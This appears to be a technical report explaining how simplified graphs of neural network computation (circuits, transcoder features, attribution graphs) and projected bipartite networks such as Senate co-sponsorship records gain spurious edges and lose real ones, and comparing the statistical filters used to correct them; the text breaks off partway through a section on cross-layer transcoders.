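# Spurious and missing connections in simplified graphs of neural network computation

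## How a network's computation becomes a graph, and how the graph can be wrong

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the numbers in those operations, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover that algorithm. It usually produces a diagram in which nodes stand for parts of the network and arrows show which parts act on which. Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs are examples. This report uses the term "summary graph" for any simplified graph that someone offers as an account of a network's computation.

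*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines an unsimplified graph whose nodes are the model's components. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another exactly when the output of the first is a direct input to the second's computation. Every edge in that graph is correct by construction, but the graph is too large for anyone to read. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) have far fewer nodes but can still reach millions of edges on short prompts. Making a graph that a person can follow requires merging or dropping nearly all of these nodes and edges, which introduces errors.

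### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An embedding turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What layer 2 adds is still present at layer 30, unless a layer in between adds its negative. Any layer can act directly on any later one, so a real edge can skip dozens of layers.

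The model alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from one token's residual stream to another's. Each head computes an attention pattern, which determines which tokens it copies from, and separately computes what information to copy. An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. The function is often ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

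### Why neurons make poor nodes

Neurons are natural candidates for nodes, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so a single label would misdescribe them. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The residual stream has to carry the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the preceding neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1.

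Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. This number is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because h is then also 0. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs, or one in ten thousand for p = 0.01. Three features can similarly share two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each feature then adds −½ of its strength to the readouts of the other two, and a ReLU removes this interference. When all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from none being present. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with few errors, because they seldom coincide and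 interfere.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular features are turned 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

Researchers have therefore looked for better nodes than neurons. A feature, in the sense that matters for summary graphs, is a direction in the network's activations that a trained dictionary picks out and that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. One way to obtain such a dictionary is to train a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute that predicts a layer's output from its input. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained, each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector, multiplied with the MLP's input and passed through a ReLU, gives the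 feature's activation z. The decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The left-hand term punishes wrong outputs and the right-hand one punishes activity, so that few features fire on any one token. Judging 50 random transcoder features without knowing where they came from, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41. Putting transcoders in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model, and summary graphs built from features describe that model in the first instance. Whether they also describe the original is a separate matter.

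### What an edge can mean

An edge from a feature A in an early layer to a feature C in a later one may stand for a weight, A's contribution to C on one input, or the effect on C of intervening on A.

The weight is the dot product of A's decoder vector with C's encoder vector. It measures how much of what A writes into the residual stream lies along the direction that C reads. It depends only on trained parameters, so it is the same for every prompt. The contribution is the weight times A's activation on a particular prompt. If the weight is 2 and A's activation is 3, A adds 6 to C's input; if A is inactive, it adds nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues show why weights and contributions need to be separated. An experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish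 one sometimes fires without the later feature firing.

Researchers measure an intervention effect by changing the model's activity as it runs. In the version Kramár and colleagues use, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, replaces A's value with the one it takes on another prompt, and subtracts the unaltered run's score from the altered run's score. Ablation is the general term for replacing a component's activity with zero, a mean or a value from another input to see what changes.

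The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, later layers never received a zero from it in training, whereas the mean of 10 removes the variation and keeps the usual level. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a component that outputs +1 and −1 equally often. Resample ablation uses the component's value from another prompt, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) recommends averaging the effects over many such samples. The choice of the other prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The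 Colosseum is in". Using values from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, while using values from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that handle the language.

Two nodes can be connected in one of these senses but not in another. Ameisen and colleagues find that features which never fire together on ordinary text can have large weights between them, which contribute nothing on any real prompt. A contribution can also exist without an effect. If A adds 6 to C's input while other features subtract 10, a ReLU keeps C at zero with or without A. Backup heads can make an effect look smaller than the contribution, because they take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the measured compensation was about 0.7 of what was lost, so a head that normally adds 10 to a logit would look as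 if it added 3. Ablating A can also change C when there is no weight between them, because A acts through an intermediate node.

### Spurious, hidden and rerouted edges

A spurious edge is a connection in the summary graph that plays no corresponding role in the original system. The simplest source is a common cause. If A drives both B and C, and there is no connection between B and C, the two still rise and fall together on every prompt, so a graph based on co-occurrence will connect them. Ablating B reveals the error because C does not change. Network scientists found the same problem earlier in projection, which links any two nodes that share a neighbour.

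Hidden edges are connections that matter in the original network but are missing from the simplified graph. Suppose A adds 5 to C and B subtracts 5. Deleting both edges leaves C unchanged, so a procedure that removes as many edges as it can without changing C will remove both, and C will have no inputs in the graph. But on a prompt where B is inactive, A changes C by 5. Testing the edges one at a time would have caught this, because deleting either one alone changes C by 5.

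Cancellation can also happen within a single node's influence, and an approximate test can then miss the node even when it tests nodes one at a time. Testing every node by intervention takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Suppose a node's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent puts the total near 0.005, a hundred times too small, and the node drops out of the list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues identified this failure in practice and wrote a correction for it. Among the worst misses that the correction repaired, one node had a direct effect 5.35 times the size of its total effect, and another had one 12.2 times the size. A third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain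 that miss.

Redundancy also hides edges. Suppose C fires if either A or B does. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still makes C fire. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the reverse experiment, restoring one clean value at a time in a corrupted run, reveals both edges. If C needs A and B together, corrupting either one reveals its edge, but restoring only one isn't enough to make C fire, so that experiment misses both. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments will leave out real edges wherever the network has the kind of gate that experiment misses.

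A rerouted edge is a direct connection drawn in place of a real chain of steps. If the network computes A → B → C and the graph shows A → C, the graph contains one spurious edge and omits two real ones. Ablating A cannot detect this, because overwriting A changes C whether A acts directly or through B. Ablating B reveals that B matters to C, but not whether A also acts on C directly. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast the chain with an arrangement in which A acts on C directly while B takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. The two look identical without path patching, which changes A's value for only one chosen recipient. Whether A → C is an error depends on what the edge means. It is correct if it means "changing A changes C", but false as a claim of direct connection, which would wrongly predict that disabling B leaves C unchanged.

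### Matching the output and matching the steps

A circuit is a subgraph of components said to carry out some behaviour. The standard check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the remainder still gives the model's answers. This measures behavioural faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output on a task. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the steps in the simplified graph match the steps the model takes, and the way to test it is to perturb both the graph and the model and compare the effects.

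*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting algorithms to explain how two computations can produce the same outputs through different steps. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the next place from the front. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and slides it left to where it belongs. Both turn 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list as well. After one step, however, selection sort holds 1, 3, 2 while insertion sort still holds 2, 3, 1. If we overwrite the first entry with a 9 at that point and let both finish, selection sort ends with 9, 2, 3 and insertion sort with 1, 9, 3. Changing the list partway through can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, even though comparing their outputs on ordinary inputs cannot.

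Networks can behave the same, or nearly the same, and still compute differently inside. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple feed-forward chain whose outputs have identical probabilities at a fixed delay. No number of trials on inputs and outputs at that delay can help tell the two apart, whereas recording a single interior unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. One run, with 99 per cent accuracy, carried the answer to a task in a single attention head, while another, with 97 per cent accuracy, needed five.

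Transcoders raise the same worry, because they replace a computation instead of only redescribing activations. Training them layer by layer limits how far their computation can differ from the model's, just as two sorting programs forced to agree on their memory after every step would probably be the same program. Olah shows that differences can still arise, using a toy model that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers this computation almost exactly. When one particular input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learns a feature for that input that links all three coordinates to all three outputs. Six of those nine connections are spurious, since in the model each coordinate affects only its own output. The transcoder learns this feature because the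 sparsity penalty is lower for one memorised feature than for three that match the model's computation. The example is deliberately tiny and doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

Two different circuit diagrams of the same behaviour can both be correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that varying the inputs leads a discovery algorithm to circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. But the scores researchers use to choose between circuits have a weakness, because ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts that remain. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a common faithfulness score, which measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the model's. For pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods, it compared this score with how often each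 circuit gave the model's own answer on unseen prompts. Depending on the method, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is harmless, because closeness of probabilities and agreement of answers are different measures, and the unseen-prompt test itself relies on resample ablation. Still, the choice of ablation had a large effect. On a task of comparing years, using circuits made by editing a published one, the rate of wrong rankings was 4.4 per cent when ablated values were replaced with values from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were replaced with zeros. When Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 stubborn cases chosen for the test, the ranking reversed in 96.

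## Projected networks: edges created by shared neighbours, and the filters that remove them

Network scientists have developed statistical tests for the spurious edges that projection creates, and these tests now have counterparts for neural networks. Researchers use projection to map relationships they cannot observe directly, such as alliances between legislators. Legislators may not describe their alliances honestly in a survey, but public records list the bills each of them sponsored. These records form a bipartite network, which has two kinds of node, here legislators and bills, and edges only between nodes of different kinds. Projection turns it into a network of legislators alone by linking any two who sponsored a bill together. The same procedure links authors who share papers, species that share islands and diseases that share patients. Projection usually creates far too many edges,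 so researchers extract a backbone, the subset of edges that pass a test of importance or significance.

### How projection creates edges

A matrix B can hold the sponsorship record, with one row for each legislator and one column for each bill. The entry Bᵢₖ is 1 if legislator i sponsored bill k, and 0 otherwise. The projection is the matrix product

P = B Bᵀ, which means Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Bᵢₖ Bⱼₖ

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. A term in the sum is 1 only if both legislators sponsored bill k, so Pᵢⱼ is the number of bills that i and j share. That number is the weight of the edge between them.

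Suppose Adams sponsored bills 1, 2 and 4, Baker sponsored bills 1 and 2, and Clark sponsored bills 2 and 3. Their rows are (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying Adams's row by Baker's, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, the number of bills they share. Clark shares one bill with each of them. All three legislators therefore have edges to one another, and bill 2 alone would have created all three edges.

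A bill with d sponsors creates d(d − 1)/2 edges, one for each pair of sponsors. By the same rule, a paper with 10 authors creates 45 edges and a paper with 100 authors creates 4,950, whether or not most of those authors ever spoke to each other. Liebig and Rao (2015), in *Fast extraction of the backbone of projected bipartite networks*, projected the record of the 108th US Senate, with 100 senators and 7,804 bills. All 4,950 possible pairs of senators shared at least one bill, so without its weights the projection contains no information about who works with whom.

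Projection also loses information. Suppose three people meet once as a group, and another three meet only in pairs, once per pair. In both trios each pair has met once, so both projections are a triangle with a weight of 1 on every side. The diagonal of P would distinguish them, because it counts each person's meetings (one each for the group, two each for the pairs), but analysts normally drop it. Even keeping the diagonal would not always distinguish the trios. If each member of the group also attends one event without the others, every diagonal entry is 2 in both cases and the matrices are identical.

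Each projected edge replaces a two-step path, from legislator to bill to legislator, with a direct connection. The edge accurately shows that two legislators sponsored a bill in common, but researchers usually want to read it as a sign that they are political allies, and many of the edges are spurious under that reading.

### Why a large number of shared bills can mean little

Legislators who sponsor many bills will share some of them by chance. To find out how many, a researcher needs a null model, a random version of the record that keeps chosen properties of the real one. The simplest kind keeps the number of bills each legislator sponsored and picks the bills at random. If there are n bills, and legislators i and j sponsored rᵢ and rⱼ of them, the probability that they share exactly x is

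C(rⱼ, x) · C(n − rⱼ, rᵢ − x) / C(n, rᵢ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the ways in which i could pick bills. The numerator counts those in which x of the picks are among j's bills and the rest are not. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its average is rᵢrⱼ/n.

In a session with 100 bills, two legislators who each sponsor 50 will share 25 on average by chance, and they will share 26 or more about 42 per cent of the time, so sharing 26 is almost no evidence of an alliance. Two legislators who each sponsor 5 bills will share a quarter of a bill on average, and chance would give them 3 or more shared bills about 6 times in 10,000. The first pair would have to share 34 bills for the overlap to be as surprising.

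A simple cut-off that keeps edges with a weight of 10 or more makes the wrong choice for both of these pairs, keeping the one with 26 shared bills and deleting the one with 3. Lowering the cut-off to 3 keeps both, along with many other chance edges. No cut-off keeps only the pair with 3. Liebig and Rao found a correlation of only 0.368 between edge weight and significance in the 108th Senate.

### Filters that use only the weights

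The cut-off just described is the global threshold. It has no null model and requires only one comparison per edge, but it tends to remove nodes with small totals, because none of their edges can reach a level that suits the busiest nodes. In *backbone*, Neal (2022) applied it to passenger traffic between 382 US airports, keeping the routes with above-average traffic. Busy routes on the East Coast dominated the result.

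Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed the disparity filter, which compares each edge with the other edges of the same node. Suppose a node has k edges, and one of them carries a share p of the node's total weight. The null model divides the total at random. It drops k − 1 points uniformly on a line from 0 to 1, which cuts the line into k pieces, one for each edge. The leftmost piece is longer than p only if all k − 1 points land beyond p, and each point does so with probability 1 − p. Every piece has the same distribution as the leftmost one, so the chance that a random share would be at least as large as the observed share is

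p-value = (1 − p)^(k − 1)

For a node with 10 edges, an edge with 40 per cent of the node's total weight has a p-value of 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. An edge with 20 per cent has a p-value of 0.13. The filter keeps an edge that passes at either end, so a small airport's main route can be kept even if it carries little of the traffic at the hub it leads to. Serrano and colleagues tested the filter on 1,078 US airports with 11,890 routes. At a significance level of 0.05, it kept 66 per cent of the airports and 17 per cent of the routes, which carried 83 per cent of the passengers.

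The disparity filter works only where weights are very uneven. If a node has k edges of equal weight, each has a share of 1/k and, for large k, a p-value of about 0.37, so none pass. Projections often come close to this because nearly every pair of nodes shares a neighbour. Neal simulated 30 people in three groups and 75 events, with an 80 per cent chance that a person attended an event of their own group and a 20 per cent chance for any other event. One pair from the same group shared 17 events and one pair from different groups shared 7, but the filter kept no edges. With 29 neighbours, an edge needs about 10 per cent of a person's total weight to pass at 0.05, which is three times an equal share. Applied to the record of the 115th Senate, the filter left most senators without edges, even at a lenient significance level of 0.1.

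### Filters that use the original record

The disparity filter uses only the edge weights when applied to a projection. It ignores how many sponsors each bill had, although a bill with two sponsors is much better evidence of a tie than a bill with 60. Filters designed for projections instead randomise the original matrix B.

The hypergeometric test uses the formula from the 100-bill example. It is also called the fixed row model because it keeps the row totals of B, the number of bills per legislator. It treats all bills as equally likely choices, which can be badly wrong. Suppose ten of the 100 bills are tributes that almost everyone signs, and the two legislators with five bills each signed only tributes. If each chose five of the ten at random, they would share three or more half the time, whereas the test gives a probability of 6 in 10,000.

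The fixed degree sequence model keeps the column totals as well. A node's degree is its number of edges, so the row and column totals of B are the degrees of the legislators and the bills. In each of the model's random matrices, every legislator sponsors as many bills as in the record, and every bill has as many sponsors. Nobody has found a formula for the resulting distribution of shared bills, so researchers sample it. The usual method, the curveball algorithm, repeatedly takes two legislators, pools the bills that only one of them sponsored, and redistributes these at random so that each legislator has the same number as before. Multiplying each random matrix by its transpose gives a random projection. The p-value for a pair of legislators is the fraction of these projections in which they share at least as many bills as in the record.

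Keeping both sets of totals fixes some statistics completely. The total weight of a projection is the sum of c(c − 1)/2 over all bills, where c is a bill's number of sponsors, so it is the same in every random matrix. Shao (2026), in *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations*, shows how easily researchers overlook this. Researchers have reported counts of nodes that share a neighbour as evidence of further structure, although the degrees completely determine these counts.

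The stochastic degree sequence model keeps the same totals only on average. It fills each cell of the matrix independently, with its own probability of containing a 1. This probability is higher for active legislators and popular bills. The chance that two legislators both sponsor a given bill is the product of their two cells' probabilities. The number of bills they share is a sum of independent yes-or-no trials with different probabilities, so a computer can calculate its distribution without generating random networks. Liebig and Rao also avoid generating them, using an approximate formula that needs only the degrees.

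Because the totals can vary from one random matrix to the next, the number of shared bills varies more than it does with exact totals, which makes the test more conservative. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) gives an example from a network of 196 cities and 100 firms, in which 26 firms have offices in both Milan and Paris. The p-value is 0.0033 with exact totals and 0.0275 with average totals. The cut-off was 0.025, half of 0.05, because the test allowed for unusually small weights as well as unusually large ones. The backbone therefore includes the edge between Milan and Paris with exact totals but not with average totals.

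### Pairings that could not have happened

A null model must exclude impossible events as well as match the totals. For example, a nursery might hold 50 play sessions in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, and two children who attend only in the morning might each play in 20. If the null model spreads their play over all 100 sessions, they share 4 on average, and 8 or more less than 2 per cent of the time. If it uses only the 50 morning sessions, they share 8 on average. Eight shared sessions would therefore look like a sign of friendship under the first null model, even though chance would explain them once attendance is taken into account.

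Neal and Neal (2024), in *Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction*, changed the stochastic model to deal with this. They set the probability of every impossible cell to zero and estimated the rest with a logistic regression on row and column totals. They tested the model on play data from 53 children at a preschool in the Midwestern United States. Observers watched randomly chosen children for 10 seconds at a time and noted whom they were playing with, recording 1,829 instances of social play. Three-year-olds and four-year-olds had separate classrooms, and some children came only in the morning or only in the afternoon.

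The ordinary stochastic model found 153 significant edges between the children. Excluding impossible pairings reduced the number to 85. Neither backbone linked children who could never have met. The edges that disappeared were between children who could meet, but whose play together had looked notable only because the null model included the possibility of playing with children who were in another room or had gone home. Neal and Neal describe these weaker edges as correctly omitted, but they had no separate record of the children's friendships to check them against. Their argument for the smaller backbone is that its null model is more realistic.

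The filters compare as follows, with legislators and bills standing for any two kinds of node.

| Filter | What the null model keeps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | There is no null model | One comparison per edge |
| Disparity filter | Each node's number of edges and total weight in the projection | A short formula for each end of an edge |
| Hypergeometric test | Bills per legislator, exactly | One formula per pair |
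| Fixed degree sequence model | Bills per legislator and sponsors per bill, exactly | Thousands to millions of random matrices |
| Stochastic degree sequence model | Bills per legislator and sponsors per bill, on average | One fit for the whole matrix, then a calculation per pair |
| Stochastic model with prohibited edges | The same averages, with impossible cells held at zero | A logistic regression, which is slower and less precise than the usual fit |

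### How far the filters agree

There is rarely an independent list of real alliances or friendships to check a backbone against, so filters have to be compared by some other standard. The software in *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks* (2025) compares the backbones' topological properties, which describe their shape but cannot establish which edges are real. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan used the fixed degree sequence model as their standard in most of their work and looked for a filter that comes close to it with less computation. They state that no projection has one true backbone.

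The comparison consists of four studies. The stochastic model needs a probability for every cell, so the first study tested nine ways of estimating these probabilities. It listed every possible matrix for 384 small sets of row and column totals, which gave the exact probabilities. The bipartite configuration model, which uses the most random probabilities that still produce the right totals on average, tied for the most accurate. It was also fast, taking about 0.026 seconds for a million cells.

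They then tested whether a more lenient significance level would offset the stochastic model's conservatism. They measured agreement on the network of cities and firms with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two backbones share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index was 0.36 when both filters used a level of 0.05, and it rose to 0.81 when they relaxed the stochastic model's level to 0.12.

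For a broader test, Neal and colleagues generated random networks of 100 authors and 100 papers with a tenth of the cells filled. They combined five distributions of the authors' totals with five of the papers' totals, and generated 100 networks for each of the 25 combinations. The hypergeometric test had an average Jaccard index of 0.863 with the fixed degree sequence model when most papers had a typical number of authors, but only 0.186 when most papers had few authors and some had many, a common pattern in real data. The stochastic model averaged 0.314 at the same significance level, apart from a special case in which every author had the same number of papers. It averaged 0.865 when they picked the best level for each combination. Where both sets of totals varied, the best level was about 0.13, which they recommend. These networks were random apart from their totals, so any edges the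 filters kept were there by chance, and the figures measure how closely the filters agree, not how accurate they are.

Only the last study, by Neal and colleagues, had a known answer. They simulated 200 legislators voting on 1,000 bills and assigned each legislator and bill at random to one of two parties. They rearranged the votes, without changing any row or column totals, until a chosen share fell within party lines. They measured each backbone's modularity, a score for how much more often edges fall inside the given groups than expected by chance. With two equal groups, it can reach 0.5. When 80 per cent of the votes were within party lines, the fixed and stochastic degree sequence models both scored about 0.49, and the hypergeometric test scored 0.39. A model that kept only the column totals scored 0.18, and one that kept only the number of 1s in the whole matrix scored 0.15. These results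 are good evidence that both row and column totals matter for finding groups, but weaker evidence about individual edges, since a backbone could join the wrong pairs within each party and still score well.

Neal found a similar result with real senators. In the 115th Senate, with 105 senators and 3,665 bills, modularity by party was 0.18 in the raw projection, 0.24 after the disparity filter and 0.47 after the stochastic model, which removed 69.7 per cent of the edges.

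*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) compares the filters edge by edge on three real networks. These link 66 organisms to the 4,873 gene families they carry, 226 countries to 1,348 exported products, and 508 ingredients to 4,454 recipes. The paper uses the fixed degree sequence model as the benchmark and corrects every filter for the number of tests. In the table, "extra" edges are those that a filter keeps but the benchmark deletes, and "missed" edges are those that the filter deletes but the benchmark keeps.

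| Projection | Edges before filtering | Kept by the benchmark | Stochastic model | Hypergeometric test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 2,145 | 882 | 0 extra, 278 missed | 1,185 extra, 0 missed |
| Countries | 24,238 | 672 | 0 extra, 381 missed | 860 extra, 0 missed |
| Ingredients | 12,455 | 373 | 0 extra, 145 missed | 0 extra, 80 missed |

The hypergeometric test removed only 78 of the 2,145 edges between organisms, so it barely worked as a filter. Catalano and Mantegna trace such errors to the average and the spread of the null distribution. If the average is too low, ordinary overlaps look exceptional and the filter keeps spurious edges. It deletes real edges if the spread is too wide, because even exceptional overlaps then fall within the range expected by chance.

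For sparse networks they derive an approximate formula for the average when both sets of totals count. In the notation of the legislator example, it is

(rᵢrⱼ/n) · (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the variance of the number of sponsors per bill, divided by the square of its average. The hypergeometric test leaves out the factor 1 + ρ. When some bills are very popular, random choices coincide on those bills more often than the test allows for. The value of ρ is 0.87 for the gene families, 0.26 for the exports and 0.02 for the recipes, so the test goes most wrong for the organisms and produces no extra edges for the ingredients. The formula itself is accurate only for the recipes, because the other two networks are too dense.

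The stochastic model gets the average about right for organisms and countries, but its spread is too wide, which explains the edges it misses. The hypergeometric test's spread is close to the benchmark's in all three networks, for reasons that Catalano and Mantegna cannot fully explain. They therefore combined the stochastic model's average with the hypergeometric test's spread. This hybrid had 100 extra edges and missed 21 for the countries, and had no extra edges but missed 121 for the organisms. It did no better than the hypergeometric test on the ingredients.

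A filter can agree with a benchmark that is itself wrong. In *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections*, Salamanos, Brughmans and Coscia (2026) instead planted the edges that a filter should find. They simulated 100 bipartite networks in which the weight between two nodes depended on their sizes and the distance between them, then strengthened some weights according to hidden networks among nodes of the same kind. Their score combines precision, the share of kept edges that are real, with recall, the share of real edges that are kept, and a perfect filter scores 1. On the hidden network with the clearer structure, a plain threshold scored 0.115, the disparity filter scored 0.282, and the noise-corrected filter, which calculates an expected weight for each edge from both of its ends, scored 0.341.

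In Salamanos and colleagues' method, the analyst chooses a null model of how the data arose, fits it to the data, and keeps edges that are stronger than the model predicts. The method scored 0.485, the highest in the comparison, when the null model was the size-and-distance rule that had produced the data. Changing only the null model, to purely random edges, lowered the score to 0.210, below the disparity filter's. Researchers with real data will seldom know the correct rule, and the comparison did not include either of the degree sequence models.

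### Thousands of tests at once

Extracting a backbone requires a separate test for every edge, and some edges will pass by luck. Among 100 legislators there are 4,950 pairs, so at a significance level of 0.05, up to about 250 pairs would pass on average even if everyone had chosen bills at random. A stricter level lets fewer edges through by luck but may not exclude them all. Neal tested 9,678 air routes at 0.001 and calculated a 99.99 per cent chance that at least one would pass by luck.

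The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false edge below the original level. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those the filter keeps, is less strict. *Large scale statistically validated comorbidity networks* (2025) controls this rate for diseases that occur in the same patients, starting from a level of 0.01.

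Correcting for multiple tests is slow with the fixed degree sequence model, because estimating a tiny p-value takes a huge number of random matrices. For 100 legislators and 1,000 bills, Neal and colleagues calculate that testing even a clear-cut edge with a Bonferroni correction takes at least 733,695 matrices, or about 14 hours on their computer. Testing an edge near the cut-off takes more than 30 million, or about 25 days, so they left the correction out of their own comparison. Their recommended level of 0.13 for the stochastic model therefore comes from uncorrected tests and may not carry over to corrected ones. When Catalano and Mantegna applied a correction, the stochastic model missed between 32 and 57 per cent of the benchmark's edges.

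Corrections also delete real edges. With 4,950 pairs, Bonferroni lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.00001. The two legislators who shared three of their five bills have a p-value of 0.0006, so their edge no longer passes, and they would need to share four. Two legislators who sponsored only two bills each, and shared both, have a p-value of 1 in 4,950, or about 0.0002. That is the lowest possible with two bills each, so the filter will delete their edge however close their alliance is.

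The same caution applies to the senators who dropped out of Neal's backbone. Jeff Sessions served for 36 days of the 115th Senate and Jon Kyl for 117, and both had edges in the raw projection but none after filtering. Neal considers this an improvement, and the filter does remove two poorly supported nodes, but the missing edges don't show that either man lacked allies.

No rule determines the right significance level. In Serrano and colleagues' airport network, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.003 cut the share of routes kept from 17 to 9 per cent and the share of airports kept from 66 to 54 per cent. Liebig and Rao kept edges whose weight was more than three standard deviations above the expected weight, a choice they call arbitrary. With this threshold, the 108th Senate network had a modularity of 0.24. Requiring ten standard deviations raised the modularity to 0.57 but broke the Senate into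 27 groups, many of them a single senator. Choosing the level that gives the highest modularity would therefore favour a filter that deletes too many edges.

### Why a significant edge does not identify a cause

A small p-value shows that two nodes share more neighbours than the null model would normally produce, but not why. In the 115th Senate, Debbie Stabenow and Gary Peters sponsored 151 bills together, while Stabenow and Ted Cruz sponsored 14. Stabenow and Peters may have coordinated, but they also belonged to the same party and represented the same state, so each could have chosen many of the same bills separately. The degree sequence models account for a bill's popularity and a senator's activity, but not for party, home state or pressure from the same lobbyist. An analyst can build such a factor into the null model, as Neal and Neal did with the children's timetables, but only after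 thinking of it and collecting the data.

Neal and Neal give an example in which the same data support opposite conclusions. Harvard students join only Harvard clubs, and Yale students join only Yale clubs. If students could join clubs at either university, the ties within each university are significant under the stochastic model, and a preference for one's own university would explain them. If the rules confined students to their own university's clubs, the null model has to exclude memberships across universities, and none of the ties are significant. The membership lists are the same in both cases, so only outside information can settle whether the students had a choice.

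A departure from the null model can be large and stable while its source remains unclear. Shao analysed 637 ratings linking 17 tourists to 80 sites, and counted chains that run from a tourist to a site, to another tourist and to another site, where the first tourist had not rated the last site. There were 2,243 fewer of these chains than in random networks with the same totals, a shortfall of 5.8 standard deviations. An exact identity divides the shortfall between a weaker tendency for active tourists to rate popular sites and a larger number of cases in which two tourists rated the same two sites. The weaker tendency accounted for 64.4 per cent of the shortfall. When Shao removed one tourist at a time, the shortfall remained every time, but the share from the weaker tendency ranged from 36.6 to 116.5 per cent.

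## Attribution graphs of a language model: what pruning and frozen attention leave out

Backbone filters start from a network that already has weights on its edges. A language model has no ready-made network of features, so circuit tracing, the method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, must build one before discarding most of it. The resulting attribution graph covers one prompt, and its edges give the linear effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. To produce it, circuit tracing replaces some parts of the model, freezes others and prunes the resulting graph, and each step can lose real connections.

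### Replacing the MLPs

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, which shortens the paths in the finished graph. The transcoder predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ. Training works much as it does for an ordinary transcoder, with the errors summed over all layers.

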